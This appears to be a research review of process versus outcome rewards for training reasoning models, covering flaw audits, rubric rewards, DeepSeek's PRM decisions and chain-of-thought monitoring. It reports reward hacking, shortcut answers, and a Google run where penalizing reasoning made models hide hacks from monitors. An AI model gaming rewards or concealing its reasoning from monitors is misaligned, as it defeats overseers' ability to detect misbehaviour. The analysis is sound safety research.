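Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model before training. On test problems after training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of the correct solutions from the policy trained with outcome rewards alone and 6% of those from the PROF policy. Taken at face value, these figures mean that 18 of the 20 points of improvement came without step scores. But the 26.28% figure comes from a separate sample of 2,000 solutions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

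The share of correct solutions with flawed steps could fall a lot even if training never penalized a flaw. As a policy reasons validly more often, fewer of its right answers come from invalid reasoning. Average accuracy on the test sets rose from 23.4% to 49.9% with outcome rewards. Suppose the untrained model's flawed share on those tests was also 26.28%, and an invalid solution stayed equally likely to reach the right answer. By Ye and colleagues' formula for expected reward, the flawed share would then have fallen to about 8%, which is what the audit found. The close match is partly luck, since the samples differ, but this effect is enough to explain most of the fall.

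The same calculation gives about 7.5% for PROF, whose best version was slightly more accurate. The filter might have contributed the remaining 1.5 percentage points. An audit would need about 2,500 solutions from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting even a true difference of 8% against 6% at the 5% significance level.

The judge's standard may also favor PROF. The audit prompt lists "skipping or jumping over intermediate steps" as a flaw, and PROF-trained policies write more steps than GRPO-trained ones. In Ye and colleagues' published examples, the PROF policy writes out the core calculations that the GRPO policy omits. The extra detail helps readers check the work, but it can lower a policy's flaw rate even if the policy makes no fewer false statements. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a model's audit cannot replace careful human judgment about unsupported jumps and the level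 of detail.

### Six kinds of flaw

To classify the flaws, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC23 and OlympiadBench. Gemini proposed categories, and four annotators checked and refined them.

| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
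| Numerical coincidence | canceling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | solving an equation to get x = −827, then writing x = 73, which is correct | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | assuming without proof that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

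Several of these are gaps in justification and contain no false statement. A PRM that checks only for incorrect steps could reasonably accept a solution that tests three cases correctly and then states a true rule.

In a miracle step, the right answer appears without a derivation. To find out where it comes from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73% of problems, depending on the test. This rose to 83% for problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems where its solutions had other kinds of flaws.

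Mang and colleagues think memorization from pretraining contributes. Lucky guessing is a weaker explanation, because many answers are algebraic expressions or integers between 0 and 999. But a model can produce the right answer among 64 candidates without having memorized it, and it can use cues in the problem to narrow the range. The annotators found only 21 miracle steps, so the difference between 83% and 63% is imprecise.

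### Rewarding solutions by rubric

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues propose having Gemini write a separate ten-point rubric for each problem that any valid method can satisfy. In the example that guides Gemini, a proof that four points form a square earns 1 point for naming properties that would suffice to show this, 6 for verifying them and 3 for linking them to the conclusion. Gemini then scores sample solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce those scores. The smaller model writes an analysis before giving a score from 0 to 10.

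This scorer detected flawed-correct solutions better than an ordinary PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, with an F1 of 0.693 against 0.381. A general model given the six categories but no rubric reached 0.549. The rubric scorer had the advantage of guidance from a much stronger model on every problem, and Mang and colleagues did not test how well Gemini would score solutions without rubrics. They also did not train a policy on the PRM, so the comparison covers only detection.

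Two policies were trained with PPO for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, one with only the outcome reward and the other with only the rubric score, so the experiment did not test the two combined. Verified Pass@1024 is the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% for the outcome-trained policy and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one.

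Most of that difference comes from solving more problems. Ordinary Pass@1024, which checks only answers, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, accounting for 26.0 of the 35.9 points. The gap between the ordinary and verified figures narrowed by the other 9.9. With so many attempts, the verified figure is also sensitive to a judge's rare mistakes. Gemini accepted about 3% of the solutions that annotators considered flawed. If a policy finds 50 flawed solutions with correct answers to a problem, and Gemini's errors are independent, Gemini has a 78% chance of accepting at least one.

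Miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while errors irrelevant to the outcome rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer derivations, which give more opportunities for small mistakes. In one of their examples, the outcome-trained policy misunderstands a sequence of reflections but reaches the correct answer by coincidence. The rubric-trained policy derives the answer properly, then makes an arithmetic mistake while checking it.

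Mang and colleagues excluded from these counts every flawed solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, because a rubric reward cannot correct a flaw it does not detect. But training on rubric scores should make full marks more common, so the exclusion probably removes more flawed solutions from the rubric-trained policy's count. The excluded solutions matter because 17.6% of the solutions that the trained scorer gave 10 out of 10 were flawed.

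The human labels give a more modest picture, computed here from the published counts.

| Policy | Correct solutions | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained | 403 | 251 | 152 | 37.7% |
| Rubric-trained | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33.5% |

The rubric-trained policy wrote about a fifth more sound solutions and the same number of flawed ones. The difference in the share of solutions that were flawed is small enough to be chance. It could also understate the improvement, since the rubric-trained policy solved more problems, and the extra ones may be harder. Annotators found nothing close to a 71% reduction in flaws overall. At most, the study shows that rubric training made one serious kind of flaw much rarer and sound solutions more common.

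Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the data that trained the reward model and judged the results, so the policy could have learned to score well with Gemini without reasoning more soundly. The human labels provide evidence against this. Measured against them, Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of the rubric-trained policy's sound solutions and 16% of the other policy's, and it missed fewer flaws in the rubric-trained policy's work.

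It is less clear whether the policy exploited the smaller scorer. Accuracy rose, so there was no collapse like the one Tan and colleagues saw when they used a judge's score without a gate. But solutions became longer. Mang and colleagues reject padding as the explanation because length and verified correctness had a correlation of −0.24. This correlation doesn't rule out padding, because harder problems tend to produce long, wrong solutions, which would make it negative even if extra text raised the rubric score. A better test would compare rubric scores for equally sound solutions of different lengths. Mang and colleagues also list the fixed scorer as a limitation.

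### When outcome training makes reasoning worse

Experiments show that whether outcome rewards alone improve reasoning depends on the task. They may have done so in Ye and colleagues' audit, where the flaw rate fell. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained models on logic tasks where a program can check both the reasoning and the answer. With outcome rewards alone, performance on abductive tasks, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, fell below that of the untrained model. Adding a reward for matching the expected reasoning, with a weight of 0.2, restored it. That reward closely resembles the test, so the improvement is less surprising than the initial decline.

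Palandye and colleagues also included an untrained model in their audit of 45 grade-school problems. GPT-4o judged 56% of its solutions valid, compared with 40% after outcome-only training. The untrained model answered only 33% of the full test correctly, so GPT-4o evidently accepted some reasoning that led to wrong answers.

Valid steps may also have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and making the model answer. If the answer is already as likely after the first few words as at the end, the rest of the reasoning has little causal importance. They also measured sufficiency by removing the answer from the reasoning, giving what remained to another model, and testing whether it reached the same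 conclusion, both with and without the question.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with final-answer rewards on 40 kinds of task. Causal importance fell in 19 of them and sufficiency in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a policy trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning seems to have been unnecessary. In a matrix manipulation task, solutions shrank to high-level plans while accuracy improved. A step scorer might find no mistake in such a plan. When rewards for both measures were added to the final-answer reward, both improved and accuracy stayed about the same.

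### Rates in stronger models

Leading models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that their outcome-trained policy had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and had annotators read one solution per problem from each of four leading models of 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the problems were chosen for inviting flaws. Some of o4-mini's flaws may reflect its tendency to skip steps.

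In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (August 2026) checked a larger set of 3,528 solutions to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for shortcuts, such as guessing a formula from memory or searching numerically where the problem calls for a derivation. Three models judged each solution by majority vote. The table covers seven of the eleven models tested.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortcuts among correct answers |
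|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were also on the panel but did not judge their own solutions. Flagging one of their solutions therefore required both remaining judges to agree, which makes a flag less likely, so some of Gemini's advantage may come from this procedure.

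Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because, on solutions labeled by experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But with those error rates, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if more than about 30% of solutions contained them. If 10% did, the panel would flag 21%. Its false alarms were probably rarer in the full audit, because the expert-labeled sample contained extra solutions that an earlier judge had flagged. Even so, a reported rate near 20% could be too high or too low.

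Some shortcuts also contain no flawed steps. One task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root of that number, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer, and a PRM that accepted every step would be correct.

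Over all solutions, right or wrong, the shortcut rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Newer versions of the models mostly took fewer shortcuts. The rate fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% in Gemini 2.5 to 13.4% in Gemini 3.1. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. A different judge scored each family, so rates are comparable only within a family, and it is unclear from these trends which part of training caused them.

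Using a strong model to catch correct solutions with flawed steps during training is harder than checking answers. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to college-level science and engineering problems for their benchmark *PRIME* (unrelated to Cui and colleagues' method of the same name). Experts found that 16.98% of them reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. In one example, a solution uses the formula for a circle's circumference to find its area and gets 4π, which is correct only because the radius is 2.

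Four specialized verifiers caught between 5% and 12% of these lucky guesses. The best checker tested, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, caught 45.92%. It would probably do better on ordinary solutions, because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which it gave inconsistent verdicts over eight trials.

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B in training, rewarding a solution only when the model accepted both its answer and its derivation. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised average accuracy over seven tests from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter policy and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They attribute the gain to fewer rewards for lucky guesses, but they did not audit the trained policies' derivations, so it is unknown whether correct answers with flawed derivations became rarer.

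## What developers report, from DeepSeek-R1 onward

Most of the policies in the experiments so far had fewer than 15 billion parameters. A few companies that train much larger models have explained why they did or didn't use PRMs. DeepSeek's explanation is the best known, and in it the company reversed its earlier view.

### Early gains from step rewards

*Math-Shepherd*'s first author worked on it as an intern at DeepSeek, where three of the co-authors were employees. The paper compares three ways of training two 7-billion-parameter models: having each model imitate its own correct solutions, PPO with a learned score for the whole solution, and PPO with a PRM's score for each step. The table gives percent accuracy.

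| Training | LLaMA2, GSM8K | LLaMA2, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO, whole-solution score | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO, step scores | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step scores came first in all four columns. Their lead over whole-solution scores made up 33% to 39% of the total gain from PPO.

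The PRM helped more when it chose among finished solutions. Training raised Mistral's accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points, and letting the PRM pick the best of many attempts then added 10.5 points, bringing accuracy to 43.5%. Much of that second gain probably came from making many attempts, since taking the most common answer also helps. With a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 256 attempts per problem, the most common answer was right on 45.4% of MATH-500 problems and the PRM's choice was right on 47.0%.

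In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. DeepSeek did not specify whether this run rewarded each step or only the whole solution. Step rewards did better when DeepSeek compared the two on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it published that comparison only as curves.

Neither paper tested PPO or GRPO with a rule-based answer checker as the only source of reward, which is how DeepSeek later trained R1 on reasoning problems. The early gains are therefore compatible with R1's results, because a step scorer can beat a learned whole-solution scorer and still add little to a reliable answer checker.

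The early experiments also left models little room to pad their text, since *Math-Shepherd* limited it to 512 tokens and *DeepSeekMath* to 1,024. When Gao and colleagues later trained with step scores normalized as in *DeepSeekMath*, accuracy held for two epochs and then collapsed.

### What DeepSeek decided

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account that September. The supplement to that account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), lists PRMs as one of two unsuccessful attempts from the early stages of the project. It gives three reasons:

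1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automated labels may not be good enough, and human labels do not scale.
3. A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training pipeline.

DeepSeek concedes that PRMs rank finished answers well and can help guide a search, but concludes that their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation they required. It also warns that its failures do not mean such approaches cannot produce effective reasoning models.

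R1 was not trained with step rewards. DeepSeek describes its method as outcome-based and contrasts it with earlier work that rewarded the reasoning process. It is easy to assume that R1 used step rewards, because it was trained with GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced along with a version for step scores.

### Steps that are hard to define

The published experiments support DeepSeek's first reason. Even in mathematics, where a line break can mark a step, policies have learned to merge or split steps to earn more reward.

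DeepSeek gives one reason for preferring GRPO to PPO that applies mainly to long reasoning. PPO's value function has to predict the final reward from a partial response, and this gets harder as outputs grow longer, because the model increasingly reflects on its earlier text and revises or contradicts it. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels predict nearly the same thing as the value function, so they should have the same trouble.

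A PRM that judges validity has a different problem with revised text. Suppose a solution contains a failed approach, an acknowledgment that it failed, and a new attempt. If the abandoned step scores 0.1 and every other step scores 0.9, the minimum is 0.1. The flawed-correct solution in the earlier tables, which never corrected its mistake, has a minimum of 0.3 and would earn more. A scorer could learn not to penalize errors that are corrected later, but one that reads left to right scores the error before reaching the correction.

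This objection applies to scoring individual steps. It is much weaker against a judge that reads the whole attempt, like the ones Tan et al. and Mang et al. used, because that judge doesn't need step boundaries and can detect whether the policy fixed a mistake.

### Judging whether a step is correct

When DeepSeek built R1, the available step labels were poor. *DeepSeekMath* had already noted that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong, although trained annotators had produced them. Xie and colleagues later found that automated labels also often disagreed with human ones.

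DeepSeek's other unsuccessful attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and uses a value model to decide which ones to pursue. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched for answers, and trained both the policy and the value model on the results. There were far more possible continuations than in a board game, and limiting the search could leave the model stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guided every step of the search, but DeepSeek found it hard to train one that scored individual steps accurately. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels serves much the same purpose, so the two failures may share a cause.

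*TreeRL* (2025) tries to avoid the separate scorer. During training, it builds search trees from the policy's own attempts and derives the step-level signal from them. The paper reports a gain and attributes it partly to the search and partly to the step-level signal. Because the signal comes from the current policy, it keeps up as the policy changes, unlike a fixed PRM. But like Monte Carlo labels, it measures a step's chance of leading to a correct answer, not whether the step is valid.

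DeepSeek's second reason is somewhat weaker than it was in January 2025, partly because of R1 itself. Feng and colleagues found that R1 was better than dedicated PRMs at finding flawed steps, and a developer can now use a reasoning model to label more steps than human annotators could. But R1's labels were less reliable on problems it could not solve, which are the problems where a developer trying to extend a model's abilities most needs reliable labels.

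### Reward hacking and the cost of retraining

DeepSeek cites the 2022 study of overoptimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton to support its claim that reward hacking is inevitable. That study used reward models that score whole responses, without step scores or an answer checker. It is good evidence that a policy can overoptimize a fixed learned reward, but it doesn't show that hacking is inevitable when step scores are clipped, gated or combined with a checker.

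DeepSeek's training conditions support the claim better than the citation does. The company explains that reinforcement learning for long reasoning can run for thousands of training steps, during which the policy may move far from its starting point. To let the policy explore, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy changes but no longer keeps it near the original model. A fixed PRM would therefore have to score text increasingly unlike its training data. Most of the published runs that stayed stable with step rewards lasted about a thousand updates or fewer.

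DeepSeek reports that two kinds of reward were robust against hacking in its work, rules and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The language model works best when the correct answer is a phrase or a single sentence, and less well for open-ended writing. Checking whether two short answers match is a much narrower task than deciding whether a step in an unfamiliar argument is valid, and it gives a policy fewer ways to mislead the judge.

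DeepSeek chose not to use any learned rewards for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, quotes the main R1 report's explanation that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. The concern therefore applied to learned scores for whole answers as well as for steps.

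DeepSeek had retrained reward models before. In *DeepSeekMath*, it generated new training data from the current policy, mixed in 10% of the old data, and continued training the reward model. Two rounds of this improved accuracy considerably for a 7-billion-parameter policy, with most of the gain in the first round. By the time of R1, whose base model has 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek considered the benefit of retraining too small to justify the resources it required.

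A PRM's overhead looks larger when compared with that of a rule-based checker. R1's training system ran its answer checkers and code tests while the model was still generating or scoring other solutions, so they added almost no time. A PRM needs memory on the same processors as the policy and has to process every rollout. But processing a rollout takes little compute compared with generating it, and the training system already had a stage for running reward models. Labeling new steps and retraining the PRM probably take more resources than running it.

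PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, later reduced the resources needed to retrain the scorer by updating it from final answers alone. This addresses DeepSeek's complaint about retraining, at least for small models, but does not help much with flawed steps that don't change the final answer.

### How much the R1 account can support

DeepSeek published no training curves or comparison runs for its PRM attempt. The supplement describes the attempt in one paragraph, without giving the model size, labeling method, aggregation rule or training length. The aggregation rule matters because Cheng and colleagues blame the summing of step scores, while DeepSeek blames the scorer. If DeepSeek summed its step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, its failure could have the same cause as the collapse at training step 25 in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If it used another rule, the failure would be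 stronger evidence against PRMs in general.

The size of the policy could matter too. DeepSeek began its work on R1 with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve either one's results on AIME problems. As their responses grew longer, both models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra reasoning effectively. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. It also says it tried the PRM early in the project. If it did so with one of the small models, the failure may have been due as much to the policy as to the scorer.

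DeepSeek's main test in this early period was accuracy on AIME problems, so its conclusion that PRMs brought limited advantages probably refers to accuracy. That conclusion leaves open whether PRMs would have reduced flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers.

Later papers have sometimes stated DeepSeek's remark more strongly than DeepSeek did. *TreeRL* cites R1 for the claim that a PRM derived from tree search brings almost no improvement in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says only that the advantages are limited relative to the extra computation, which would also be true of a modest improvement that required a lot of computation.

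Still, R1's success is strong evidence that a developer can train a highly capable reasoning model without step rewards. Developers choosing a method after R1 knew that the simpler one worked at full scale, while step rewards had been tested publicly only on much smaller models.

### What other developers have disclosed

Moonshot AI also trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 without PRMs. Its report, published in the same month as R1, lists PRMs, value functions and tree search among the complex techniques that its approach did not need. A value function would penalize a wrong turn in a long solution, but Moonshot considers wrong turns useful as long as the model recovers from them, because it learns to notice and correct errors. Rewarding only the final answer leaves the model free to do this. The report does not describe a failed attempt to use PRMs.

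Alibaba's Qwen team used a learned score in training, but for whole solutions. In its report on Qwen2.5-Math, from September 2024, the reward for a solution was

r = σ(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1),

where r_m is the reward model's score, σ is the logistic function, and r_v is 1 if a rule-based checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so a right answer earns between 0 and 1 and a wrong one between −1 and 0. However much the policy exploits the learned score, a wrong answer cannot outrank a right one. Among right answers, the learned score decides the order, so the policy can still gain by exploiting it there.

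The team later built the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs that many of the experiments above used. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduced them, tested them on choosing among finished solutions and finding errors, but did not train a policy with them. This matches DeepSeek's concession about where PRMs are useful.

DeepSeek returned to learned judgments of reasoning in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs. DeepSeek starts its report from the problem that a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning, and that a proof often has no final answer to check. It trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list the problems it finds, and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek then rewarded the proof-writing model for high scores and for assessing its own proofs accurately.

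A verifier trained only to match human scores could give a flawed proof the right score but list flaws that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore added a second check on whether the listed flaws were real, and included the result in the verifier's reward. As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on difficult proofs and used the combined verdicts as new training labels. These eventually replaced human labeling. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard math competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, when given a large amount of computation per problem.

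This design partly addresses all three of DeepSeek's earlier objections. It needs no step boundaries, its verifier reasons before judging, and much of the relabeling is automatic. It shows that DeepSeek did not reject learned rewards in every case, and that the company was willing to take on the work of updating a verifier when sound reasoning was itself the goal. It does not show that step scores work, because the verifier scores whole proofs and the design used no answer checker.

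Other developers' descriptions are too general to classify. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. That could describe outcome rewards, step rewards or a mixture, so models described this way can't be classified as trained with or without a PRM.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, describes common practice across the field. It says that reinforcement learning generally does not supervise this reasoning directly, and shapes it only through its contribution to a highly rewarded final answer. This agrees with what DeepSeek and Moonshot report, but a summary of the field cannot establish what any particular company did.

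### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers also have reason to be cautious about rewarding or penalizing a model's thoughts, because doing so can make the thoughts less informative. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers read them to find out whether a model is cheating.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. It gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Vincent Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and was not part of training any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon.

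During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the hacking itself did not decline. Solution features that usually accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty had no access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the thoughts caused the decline in mentions.

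The 61% refers to words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If the model began with 100 hacks, 11 silent and 89 mentioned, and hacks increased by the same 26% as their typical features, it ended with 126, 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

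Anthropic has had accidents similar to Google's. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, criticizes them in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). Redwood warns that developers may miss misbehavior in the affected models or mistake deliberate misbehavior for an accident. If a developer uses those models' reasoning to start training a new model, that model could partly inherit the habit of concealment.

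Google's penalty fell on text that revealed a shortcut. The shortcut works just as well if the model never mentions it, so the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the mention. A PRM, by contrast, marks down a step because it is false or does not follow from earlier ones. Later steps in a derivation are supposed to depend on earlier ones, so deleting a false step may leave a gap that a good scorer can detect. The model then has some incentive to replace the false step with a valid one.

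The difference shrinks when the written steps don't produce the answer. Mang and colleagues found solutions in which the correct answer appeared without a derivation, and Yu and colleagues found tasks where the reasoning had little influence on the answer. In such cases, a policy could satisfy a PRM by writing a plausible derivation for an answer it had reached another way. The step score, like Google's penalty, would then change what the model writes but not how it gets its answers. An audit of the same text could also miss this, and could show fewer flawed steps when the policy had only become better at hiding them.

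A developer can reduce this risk by applying step scores only to the solution the model presents to the user and leaving the thoughts before it unscored. The thoughts would remain more useful for monitoring, and the model could make and correct mistakes in them without penalty. The presented solution might become sounder, but the PRM would no longer judge the reasoning that produced the answer.
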